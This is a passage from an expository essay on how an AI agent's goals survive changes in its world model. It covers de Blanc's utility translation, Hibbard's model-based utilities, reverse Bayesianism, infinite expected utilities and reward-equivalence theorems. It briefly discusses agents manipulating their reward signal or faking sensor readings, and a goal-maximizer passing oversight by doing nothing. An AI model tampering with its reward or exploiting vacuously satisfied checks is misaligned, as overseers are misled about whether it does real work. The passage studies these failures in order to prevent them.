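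Häggström credits Armstrong with a suggestion that lies between these extremes. We could picture an AI's goal as a point that moves as the machine learns and reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere, and if the three moral conditions hold, it can come to rest in only one place. There might instead be a limited number of resting places, or none, in which case the goal would never settle. If the number is limited, designers couldn't expect just any goal to last, but they could try to start the machine's goal near a resting place that people would find acceptable.

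## Translating a utility function into a new model

Yudkowsky's programmer had no general way to find "carbon" inside a model that her machine had built. De Blanc worked on an easier version of her problem, in which the old and new models are both small enough to write out in full. He wanted a procedure that would translate a utility function from the old model to the new one without anyone having to interpret the new model.

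A goal defined by a reward signal would survive any change of model, but he rejected that option because the agent might learn to manipulate the signal instead of changing the world, as it might with the camera images of diamonds.

### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc's method applies to what he calls finite state models. Such a model has a fixed list of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both the move and the reading may depend partly on chance.

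In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it steps into the wall at either end it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end.

Matrices can describe such a model completely. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. The output matrix $A$ has a column for each state and a row for each sensor reading. De Blanc calls the four-cell model $O_0$ and marks its matrices with a 0. In its matrix for stepping right, the third column has a 1 in the fourth row and 0 elsewhere, because a step right from the third cell always leads to the fourth. The second and third columns of its output matrix are identical, because the sensor reads "neither end" in both cells.

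Now suppose the agent adopts a new model, $O_1$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old ones. The entry $\phi_{js}$ is the degree to which new state $s$ counts as old state $j$. The new utility of $s$ is then an average of the old utilities:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_j \phi_{js}\, U(j)$$

A new state that counts half as an old state worth 1 and half as one worth 0 gets a utility of 0.5.

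He sets three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models. The names of their states make no difference.
2. If the models are identical apart from those names, $\phi$ should pair each state with its exact counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly identical, $\phi$ should come close to such a pairing.

The second requirement has little use of its own, since nobody needs to replace a model with a copy, but it is a special case of the third. De Blanc supports the third by saying that we can expect the two models to resemble each other because they describe the same reality. This assumption is fair for corridors but weaker for Tegmark's machine, whose first model contained souls and whose last didn't.

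To find $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. It need not be a true inverse. If both maps are good, each model can simulate the other. The agent could translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. This result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

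He measures how far a prediction falls short with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the approximation,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the two agree, and infinite when $q$ gives no chance to something that can really happen. For a pair of matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The best $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ are those that minimise the total:

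$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The first two terms measure how well the old model stands in for the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the sensor terms, which makes their dimensions clash. The version here follows his text, which compares $A_0\phi$ with $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ with $A_0$.)

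### The corridor with a fifth cell

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Most people would say it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

His program started from random values for the two maps and improved them in small steps, which sometimes left it stuck at a solution that no small step could improve. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$, with the cells numbered from the left:

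| New cell | What it counts as in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 |
| 2 | Cell 2 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) and cell 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | Cell 3 |
| 5 | Cell 4 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and only the new middle cell is divided. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The goal is still to stand at the right end, and nobody had to tell the program which new cell that was.

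The formula shows why the middle cell has to be shared between the old second and third cells. If it counted entirely as the old third cell, the old model would predict that a step right from it reaches the end of the corridor. The step actually reaches the new fourth cell, so the divergence would be infinite unless $\phi^{-1}$ allowed some chance that the old right end is the new fourth cell. The same problem arises on the left if the middle cell counts entirely as the old second cell.

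De Blanc remarks that the agent can translate from one model to the other and back and nearly recover what it started with. This is true of the end cells, and fairly true of the old third cell, which maps back to itself about 86% of the time. But the new middle cell maps back to itself only 28% of the time, and otherwise almost always to one of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable when five states are translated into four and back.

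The same map translates goals that de Blanc didn't try. If the agent's author had wanted it to stand in the third cell from the left, the old utilities would be 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the new ones would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would walk past the third cell and stop in the fourth, so its goal would have become "stand next to the right end".

In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same cell. The utility function records only the cell, so both descriptions produce the same four numbers and must get the same translation. If the author was counting from the left, perhaps because a socket is three paces from the door, the agent will end up in the wrong place, and it can't discover this by studying the structure of the two models. De Blanc's first requirement makes the method usable on models without readable labels, which a machine that learns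 for itself is likely to produce. But it also means discarding the author's words, the only evidence of which description she had in mind.

The preference for the fourth cell is also narrow. De Blanc doesn't report scores for rival maps, but the formula is simple enough to calculate them by hand. With natural logarithms, the total for his best pair of maps is about 6.9. A rival $\phi$ that counts both the third and the fourth new cells as the old third cell can get a total as low as about 7.3. Under that map the two cells would tie, and the agent could stop at the first it came to. The method returns only the best map and doesn't show how close the other scores were.

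### Criticisms and limits

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says he wants to start work on the problem rather than settle it. The method takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc leaves continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and models made of many interacting parts to others. He does not apply the method to his own example of temperature in quantum physics.

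He also suggests that he may be wrong to distinguish uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. A designer could instead give the agent one large model with utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

One objection is that an agent seldom needs to construct $\phi$ from scratch. The evidence that persuades a scientist to adopt a new theory usually also shows how the new quantities relate to the old ones. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities that agree with the old rules at low speeds. A method that uses only the two finished models ignores this information. The objection is weaker when the agent gets its new model from someone else, or when a learning algorithm replaces the old model entirely.

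Another objection concerns goals that can be met more or less fully. Suppose an agent wants a room as warm as possible and its old model records temperature in whole degrees. If the new model records tenths and $\phi$ rounds each reading down, the translated utility rises only at whole degrees. The agent will see no benefit in warming the room from 20.1 to 20.9 degrees and a large one in warming it from 20.9 to 21.0.

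Because $\phi$ gives probabilities, it can smooth out the steps, but only partly. Suppose the agent in the corridor wanted to be as far right as possible, with old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The new utilities are 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. They rise with every cell, but by smaller amounts in the middle, and this can change what the agent does. With five evenly spaced utilities from 1 to 4, it would be indifferent between the second cell and a coin toss between the first and third. After de Blanc's translation it prefers the second cell, because the coin toss is worth only about 1.75. The agent has become averse to a risk it used to be neutral about, only because its corridor has an extra cell.

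A designer could add a preference for smooth utility functions. The agent would then choose the smoothest function that gives the new states matching each old state an average utility equal to that old state's utility. But this requires a further value judgement that the goal's author would have wanted smoothness.

The method also gives no sign when a translation fails. The minimisation yields some $\phi$ for any two models of the right kind, and $U \circ \phi$ then gives every new state a number. If an astronomer's old model contained Vulcan and her new one didn't, the method would still find the new states that most resembled a sighting of Vulcan and score them highly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation, a "linear ontology translation", which is a linear function that recovers the features of one ontology exactly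 from those of another. Such a function may not exist, but then the designer can at least tell that something has been lost.

### Matching a description to a learned model

A designer could define the goal without referring to the old model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) considers agents that have to learn their model of the world, so nobody can write a utility function over the model's states in advance. Instead, the designer writes a specification, which might be a text description, a set of pictures or a recording of someone's voice. Once the agent has a model, it looks for a structure in the model that matches the specification and computes utility from the state of that structure. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

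How well a designer can specify a utility function depends on what she knows about the environment. She can write the model and the utility function together if she knows the environment completely, as in chess, but she can't write a specification at all if she knows nothing about it. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes, because designers know that it contains people, businesses and crops but can't program a complete model of it.

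He works through a small case in which the environment has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true when exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, except that this rule goes wrong 1% of the time. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. Its utility is 1 when one particular action equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

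When the agent starts work, no variable in its model fits this description. It then watches $s$ and $v$ repeat a sequence of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, which is too few to keep track of a place in a sequence of seven. The agent infers that there must be a third variable, and this is the only one that fits the description.

Hibbard designed this to solve a different problem, which is that an agent rewarded for its sensor readings would fake perfect ones if it could. His agent also has a switch that replaces its readings with any it chooses, but it leaves the switch alone because it needs real readings to estimate $r$. He notes that this incentive depends on the 1% of steps that are unpredictable, since an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world no longer needs real readings.

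In the corridor, a specification would preserve the distinction that de Blanc's method loses. "The third cell from the left" and "the cell next to the right end" match one cell in the old model and different cells in the new one, so the agent would go to the cell its author described. Hibbard says that there may be no unobserved variable to match, or several. Vulcan is an example of the first case and jade of the second. He says that an agent in either position may fail, or may keep learning in the hope of finding a match.

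The difficulty now lies in matching the specification to the agent's model. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for this exists and doesn't discuss how it works. The specification is also written in the designer's concepts, so it can go out of date. If the agent in his example later found a fourth variable that it couldn't observe, "the environment variable that is not observed" would become ambiguous, even though its words would still mean the same thing.

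Hibbard argues that, under some standard assumptions, an agent able to modify its utility function won't choose to. He also accepts that, as a learning agent's model changes, the agent may attach the same specification to different structures. It could then keep the specification but lose what the author meant by it, as the diamond machine did.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

De Blanc's agent already had a view about every cell and only needed to carry it over. Discoveries also bring things that nobody had a view about. Economists call this growing awareness, and the best-known theory of it is Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back or sinking when he planned his voyage, but couldn't have considered discovering a new continent.

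In their model, a state is a complete list of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to nine, of which five are new. Adding a third act instead raises it from four to eight, because each old state splits in two according to the new act's consequence. Each of these eight states belongs to exactly one old state, so the model already contains a version of de Blanc's $\phi$ and no search for it is needed.

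Karni and Vierø then ask how a person's probabilities should change. Their rule is that the ratios between the old states stay the same. If $\pi$ is the old probability, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $s$ and $t$ are any two old states that the person thought possible,

$$\frac{\pi'(s)}{\pi'(t)} = \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(t)}$$

Suppose Columbus thought he had a 50% chance of reaching India, a 30% chance of turning back and a 20% chance of sinking, and then came to think there was a 40% chance of an unknown continent in the way. The first three probabilities would fall to 30%, 18% and 12%. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states, and the probabilities of the remaining states grow in proportion. Here the old states' probabilities shrink in proportion to make room for new states, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule "reverse Bayesianism". The rule doesn't determine the 40%.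 They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either.

They derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. One of these, "invariant risk preferences", matters a great deal for goals. Under this assumption, a person ranks gambles over the old consequences the same way after the discovery as before, so the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old consequence, apart from an arbitrary choice of scale. If Columbus thought reaching India was worth as much as a coin toss between drowning and some greater prize, he still thinks so after the discovery, but his new utility function can give the new continent any value.

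The theory therefore assumes away most of what makes an ontological crisis difficult. It describes a person whose list of consequences gets longer while everything already on it keeps its meaning and value. But when the chess robot discovered the committee, "a win against one good player" and "a win against a committee that plays like one" replaced "a win against a good player" on its list. Invariant risk preferences apply only to consequences on both the old and new lists, so they don't cover either of the robot's new entries.

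This assumption is common in the field. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that work on games between players with limited awareness makes it implicitly. Later versions of the theory have relaxed other assumptions. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a new consequence to make some formerly possible states impossible, which a model of a chemist giving up phlogiston would need. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover something they can't yet imagine, and who assign a utility to it even though it may not exist. That could make an agent suitably cautious about the unknown, but the agent would still have to decide what a particular discovery was worth after making it.

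### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

Philosophers have mostly attacked the rule about probabilities. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson accept that it may hold within the restricted models its defenders use, but deny that rationality requires it in general. In one of their examples, you are deciding whether to see a film at a cinema with a simple-minded owner. You know the film will be in French or German, and will be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. Since the owner is simple-minded, you expect it to be easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

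Suppose you had thought the film equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. If you now think there is an 80% chance that its language is easy, and that 70% of films with easy language and 40% of those with difficult language are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 64%. The ratio of thriller to comedy has gone from 1:1 to 16:9, and you don't seem to have done anything irrational.

Their other examples add a possibility instead of subdividing the old ones. You see your partner going into your best friend's house after she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. That makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, though you had already considered both. Similarly, special relativity changed physicists' confidence in old claims about whether the measured speed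 of light depends on how the observer is moving.

A defender might say that "the speed of light is the same for every observer" expressed a different proposition before Einstein, so the old proposition's probability never changed. This is close to Feyerabend's view that the meanings of words change when the theory does. Steele and Stefánsson call this defence ad hoc, and point out that the claim is the same one from the physicist's own point of view. A defender might also say that the filmgoer was careless, because she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she couldn't have drawn the conclusion without the idea of easy and difficult language, which she didn't yet have in mind.

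Another reply splits the episode into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibilities, with the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something separate that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson see no motive for this split, since nothing happens in the second step that the person could be learning from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently, in response to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. The person first revises her set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to the revised set. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. For goals, de Blanc's $\phi$ is an attempt at that first stage.

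Steele and Stefánsson attribute the problem to how the old propositions relate to everything else. When a person's awareness grows, they understand "the film is a thriller" differently because it is now connected to the difficulty of the language. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it doesn't, so there is no general rule for changing beliefs as little as possible.

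Steele and Stefánsson don't extend this to goals. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they say of an agent's ends that "we simply take them as given". But one of the book's examples suggests that the same trouble arises for goals. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when importing coal seemed to some people a workable alternative. The decision-makers didn't know that burning coal would warm the planet. Suppose they had been indifferent between a town heated by coal and one heated by hydropower. After learning about the greenhouse effect, they would prefer hydropower, so their ranking of two old consequences would seem to have changed.

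Karni and Vierø could answer that the old consequence was "a town heated by coal, with no harm to the climate", that its value has not changed, and that the harm belongs to a new consequence. This keeps risk preferences invariant, but it reads into the preferences of people in 1904 a condition about the climate that none of them had thought of. They could just as well have been ranking "a town heated by coal, whatever that involves", in which case the discovery changed how much they valued it.

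## Exact conditions for undefined, equivalent and already satisfied goals

De Blanc's corridor example has five cells, and Karni and Vierø's Columbus example has a short list of consequences, so both are finite. An agent can also discover that there are infinitely many of the things its goal counts. The goal may then have no definite value, even if all its terms are clear.

### Infinite totals

In an invented example, an agent wants to maximize the total happiness of all inhabited planets. Its old model contains a thousand such planets, so it adds their thousand happiness scores. It then learns that the universe is infinite, with infinitely many planets that score +2 and infinitely many that score −1. If it alternates between happy and unhappy planets, the total rises by 1 with every pair, without limit. If it counts three unhappy planets for each happy one, the total falls by 1 with every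 group of four, without limit. Both orders count every planet exactly once. The old goal didn't specify an order because a finite sum is the same in any order.

The general rule depends on adding up the positive scores and the negative scores separately.

| Positive scores add up to | Negative scores add up to | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A finite number | A finite number | The same finite number in any order |
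| Infinity | A finite number | Infinity in any order |
| A finite number | Minus infinity | Minus infinity in any order |
| Infinity | Minus infinity | Depends on the order, and may never settle |

The last row can apply even when the scores shrink towards zero. For example, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.693, but adding the same terms in a different order, with two negative terms after each positive one, gives half that.

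The goal is undefined only in the last row. A total of plus infinity is a definite value, but it doesn't help an agent choose an action, a problem Bostrom drew attention to in a 2011 paper on infinite ethics. An agent can presumably change only a finite part of the universe, and adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it the same size. All the agent's actions then produce equally good worlds, whether it saves a billion people or does nothing.

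If an agent gives even a one-in-a-million chance to an infinitely good universe, the expected utility of every act is infinite. If it also gives some chance to an infinitely bad one, the expected utility becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists several repairs that philosophers have proposed. The most prominent is expansionism, proposed by Peter Vallentyne in 1993. It compares two acts inside a region and lets the region grow. An act is better if it stays ahead however large the region becomes. An act that makes one planet happier by 1 is ahead by 1 in every region that includes the planet, so the tie disappears. But expansionism makes location matter. A universe where happy and unhappy planets alternate as one travels outward ranks above a universe where three unhappy planets follow each happy one, although the two could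 contain exactly the same planets in different places.

Another repair uses hyperreal numbers, a number system in which an infinite number plus one is larger than the infinite number alone. This also breaks the tie, but giving the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … a value requires an arbitrary choice, because the running total is 1 after every odd step and 0 after every even one. "Limit-discounting" gives later goods slightly less weight and then takes the limit as the discount shrinks to zero, which values the same series at one half. A simpler option is to count only what happens in some bounded part of the universe, which means giving no weight to anyone outside it.

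In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many of these repairs lead to the same advice in practice: if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. The agent in the example could then go back to adding up the planets it can reach. Tarsney and Wilkinson think the serious trouble comes from improbable physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more pessimistic in *On infinite ethics*. He points to proofs that some otherwise plausible principles can't all be true of infinite worlds, and complains that the existing proposals give no guidance on a great many choices. On both views, the agent still has to choose a repair, since "as large as possible" doesn't favour any of them.

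### Expected utilities that don't converge

Expected utility is also a sum, over hypotheses instead of planets, so it can fail in the same ways even if every possible world is finite. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it gains, and it considers infinitely many hypotheses. Under hypothesis $n$, which has probability $2^{-n}$, it gains $2^n$ paperclips. Each hypothesis adds $2^{-n} \times 2^n = 1$ to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. If the agent instead loses $2^n$ paperclips under each odd-numbered hypothesis, the sum becomes $-1 + 1 - 1 + 1 - \cdots$, which doesn't converge.

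De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that a very broad learner can't avoid such hypotheses. His agent acts and observes in turn, and it gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. Its utility depends on the endless sequence of its observations and has no upper limit. He also assumes that a program can calculate, for any given amount of utility, observations that guarantee at least that much, and that a program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each environment. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined.

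The proof relies on how quickly a computer program's output can grow with its length. As the agent goes down its list of programs, the probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. The largest output among the programs up to a given point grows faster, infinitely often, than any computable function. De Blanc uses these outputs to build environments that deliver enormous utility, and infinitely many of them add at least 1 to the sum. These environments ignore the agent's actions, so they add the same amounts to every policy's sum. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of them remain consistent with whatever the agent has seen.

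An agent's goal can therefore stop guiding it when the agent considers more hypotheses. A paperclip machine that considers only what it can make from the Earth's iron has a finite expected utility. If its designers let it consider every computable environment, the same goal no longer ranks its policies, although the machine has learned nothing about paperclips and may consider all the new hypotheses unlikely. Yudkowsky's first design for a diamond maximizer avoided this problem only because it considered universes of limited size.

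De Blanc lists four possible repairs. The designer could define utility over the world instead of over observations, which he thinks would be more sensible, since people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. The theorem would then no longer apply, and whether the sum converges would depend on the utility function. The designer could also use a utility function that no program can compute, and de Blanc gives one that is unbounded but has a finite expected value. A third repair is to allow fewer hypotheses. The fourth and simplest is to bound utility, which guarantees convergence. In a similar setting, his earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) showed that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

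However, limiting utility changes the goal. Suppose the designer gives $n$ paperclips a utility of $n/(n+1000)$, which never reaches 1. The original agent would choose a coin toss for 3,000 clips or none over a certain 1,000, because the toss yields 1,500 on average. The repaired agent takes the certain 1,000, which has a utility of 0.5 against 0.375 for the toss. The limit also doesn't help in an infinite universe. If there are already infinitely many paperclips, utility is as high as it can go whatever the agent does, so all acts tie again.

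An agent may have no best policy even when its utility is bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. For example, suppose that pressing a button at step $n$ has utility $1 - 1/n$ and never pressing it has utility 0. The agent can calculate the exact value of every policy, but whenever it plans to press the button, pressing later would be better. The paper avoids this problem by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button example violates this requirement because a history in which the agent first presses at step one million is identical for 999,999 steps to one in which it never presses, yet their utilities are almost 1 and 0.

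### Goals as rankings of policies

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the distinction between syntax and meaning in linguistics to define when two goals are equivalent. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but mean the same thing. Abel and Ho suggest treating the numbers in a reward function, which scores each step of an agent's experience, as the syntax of a goal. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. In the account they develop in most detail, a goal's meaning is the order in which it ranks policies, which are rules for what to do in each state.

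A hypothetical town can spend a grant on trees (act $a$), on drains (act $b$) or half on each (act $c$). One official wants to maximize shade, and another wants to maximize flood protection. At first they believe that trees only give shade and drains only prevent floods. Then engineers discover that tree roots soak up rainwater and that the local soil blocks any drain within weeks.

| Act | Shade and flood protection, old model | Shade and flood protection, new model |
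|---|---|---|
| $a$: trees | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| $b$: drains | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| $c$: half of each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |

In the old model, the first official ranks the acts $a$, $c$, $b$ and the second ranks them in the reverse order. In the new model, both rank them $a$, $c$, $b$. Their goals have become equivalent, though neither has changed her mind about what she wants.

The equivalence also extends to gambles, such as coin tosses between acts, because every act in the new model gives exactly twice as much flood protection as shade. If the officials merely ranked the three acts alike, they could still disagree about gambles. For example, if act $c$ gave only 0.2 of flood protection, both officials would still rank the acts $a$, $c$, $b$. But the first would be indifferent between $c$ and a coin toss between $a$ and $b$, since both give 0.5 of shade on average, while the second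 would prefer the coin toss, which gives 1 of flood protection on average.

Two goals can also have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. The difference doesn't affect an agent that always finds the best policy, but many learning algorithms don't always find it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore suggests that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

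Some rankings don't correspond to any reward function of the usual kind, in which the reward depends only on the current step. Abel and Ho report a theorem from 2021 that every finite environment has a way of dividing policies into good and bad that no such reward can express. For example, suppose a driver has to use the same side of two roads, left on both or right on both. If each road is rewarded separately, the totals for "left, left" and "right, right" add up to the same amount as the totals for "left, right" and "right, left", so both good policies can't score higher than both bad ones. If the driver's model also records which side she used on the first road, a reward can express the rule. A change of ontology can therefore let an agent represent a goal it couldn't represent before.

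### Rewards that give the same ranking

The best-known way to change a reward function without changing the ranking is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often add small rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. To do this safely, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

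$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. Over a whole history $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the additions cancel, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

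Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent can't change where it starts. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the condition in another form. An added reward preserves the ranking for any original reward exactly when all policies are equally good under the added reward alone.

Abel and Ho illustrate this with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Suppose she gets a point for every minute she improves. By alternating between 250 and 240 minutes, she earns 10 points every second day forever and never breaks 240. If she also loses a point for every minute she slows down, each cycle adds up to zero, ignoring discounting. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that weren't based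 on a potential. They also proved that, if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, adding any such reward may lead the agent to a worse policy.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the complete condition for a given environment with finitely many states and actions. Two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if one can turn into the other through some combination of three changes:

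- potential-based shaping
- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- "S′-redistribution", which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

Reward functions can also be nearly equivalent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when both functions rank policies the same way.

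Only some of these changes are sure to keep rewards equivalent when an agent corrects its beliefs about what its actions lead to. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that rewards related by potential-based shaping remain equivalent under any such correction, because the shaping terms cancel however likely each step is. The same is true of multiplying by a positive number. Redistribution, however, depends on the probabilities, so a correction can break the equivalence.

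Suppose a courier who crosses a bridge has an equal chance of being early or late. One employer pays 2 either way. Another pays 102 for arriving early and charges 98 for arriving late. Both rewards average 2, so they are equivalent. Then the courier learns that she is early 60% of the time. The first reward still averages 2, but the second now averages 22. Other payments that averaged 2 before could now have any average. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities of an action's results have changed, a reward function that used to be equivalent to the original can give that action any average reward.

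The theorem allows rewards of any size, so many practical cases would be less severe than it suggests. If every payment must be between −10 and 10, the rewards that averaged 2 before the courier's discovery will average between 0.4 and 3.6 after it. The result also requires a reward that depends on how an action turns out, because there is nothing to redistribute if reward depends only on the state and the chosen action.

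Even potential-based shaping assumes that the set of states stays the same, so it doesn't determine what happens in a full ontological crisis. An agent that discovers a new state has to give it a potential, and two rewards that differed only by shaping stay equivalent only if the designer extends both to the new state in a matching way.

### The same ranking and the same meaning

The two officials still want different things, although their goals now rank the town's options alike. Suppose a builder offers a paving material that absorbs water, with a shade of 0 and flood protection of 3. One official will rank it first, while the other will rank it tied for last with the drains. So goal equivalence, meaning that the goals rank all available courses of action alike given a model, can end when the agent gets a new option as well as when it gets a new model.

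This gives some reason to doubt that a goal's meaning is just its ranking of policies. Abel and Ho suggest that the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more are semantically similar. They are similar for someone who eats every meal either in a restaurant or from her own stove. But if she discovers a shop that delivers cooked dinners, she can eat out less without cooking more. A defender of the ranking view could reply that a goal's meaning is its ranking in every possible environment, not just the current one. That is a better account of meaning, but it sets a much stronger condition for two goals to have the same meaning, and the two officials' goals don't meet it.

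On Kripke's view, wanting to see Hesperus and wanting to see Phosphorus meet the condition for equivalence if both goals concern the planet itself. The discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus showed that the goals had always had the same object, so an agent can list them as one goal. The town discovered only that one act happens to provide both shade and flood protection, so these should remain separate goals even while a single plan serves both.

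The difference also matters when someone tries to learn a goal by watching behaviour. A visitor who sees the town plant trees can't tell which official was in charge. Skalse and colleagues note that when two reward functions lead to the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can separate them. They suggest collecting data from several environments, since goals that agree in one may disagree in another. The visitor, for example, could look at a town where drains work.

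### Three instructions about phlogiston

Like "Vulcan", the empty term "phlogiston" makes some goals impossible and others trivial, provided that sentences about it are still true or false. "Produce phlogiston" requires there to be something that is phlogiston and that the chemist has made. "Let none escape" requires everything that is phlogiston to stay in the jar:

$$\exists x\,(\text{Phlogiston}(x) \wedge \text{Made}(x)) \qquad\qquad \forall x\,(\text{Phlogiston}(x) \rightarrow \text{Stays}(x))$$

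If phlogiston does not exist, the first formula is false and the second is true, whatever the chemist does. A small change to an instruction can move it from one case to the other.

| Instruction | Result when there is no phlogiston |
|---|---|
| Produce phlogiston | No act succeeds |
| Let no phlogiston escape | Every act succeeds |
| Maximize the amount of phlogiston | Every act scores 0, which is also the highest possible score |
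| Let less than 1% of the phlogiston escape | Undefined, because the share is 0 divided by 0 |

The maximizer has no phlogiston, but no other policy does better, so it acts perfectly by its own standard. A supervisor who checks only whether the machine has found a best policy would therefore approve of a machine that does nothing.

Because phlogiston doesn't exist, "produce phlogiston and let none escape" is impossible, while "if you produce phlogiston, let none escape" is trivially met. A list of safety rules tends to contain conditional instructions like the second, so it can look fully satisfied when the things it was meant to control aren't in the agent's world model.

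### Detecting vacuous success

Engineers who check computer chips have dealt with trivially true requirements since the 1990s. Before a chip goes into production, they write its requirements as logical formulas, and a program called a model checker tests whether every possible run of the design satisfies them. A typical requirement is that every request gets a reply. A design that never makes a request meets this requirement, but the engineer learns nothing about its replies. Computer scientists call this a vacuous pass.

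Ilan Beer and his colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings.

The figure of 20% comes from one laboratory's experience of early runs, when designs are still full of mistakes, so it isn't an estimate for finished chips or for goals in general. "Always" also seems too strong. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies reporting that verifiers don't regard every vacuous pass in practical work as a problem. A rule can pass vacuously because the design is good. For example, a rule that requires an alarm whenever a buffer overflows passes vacuously if the buffer never overflows.

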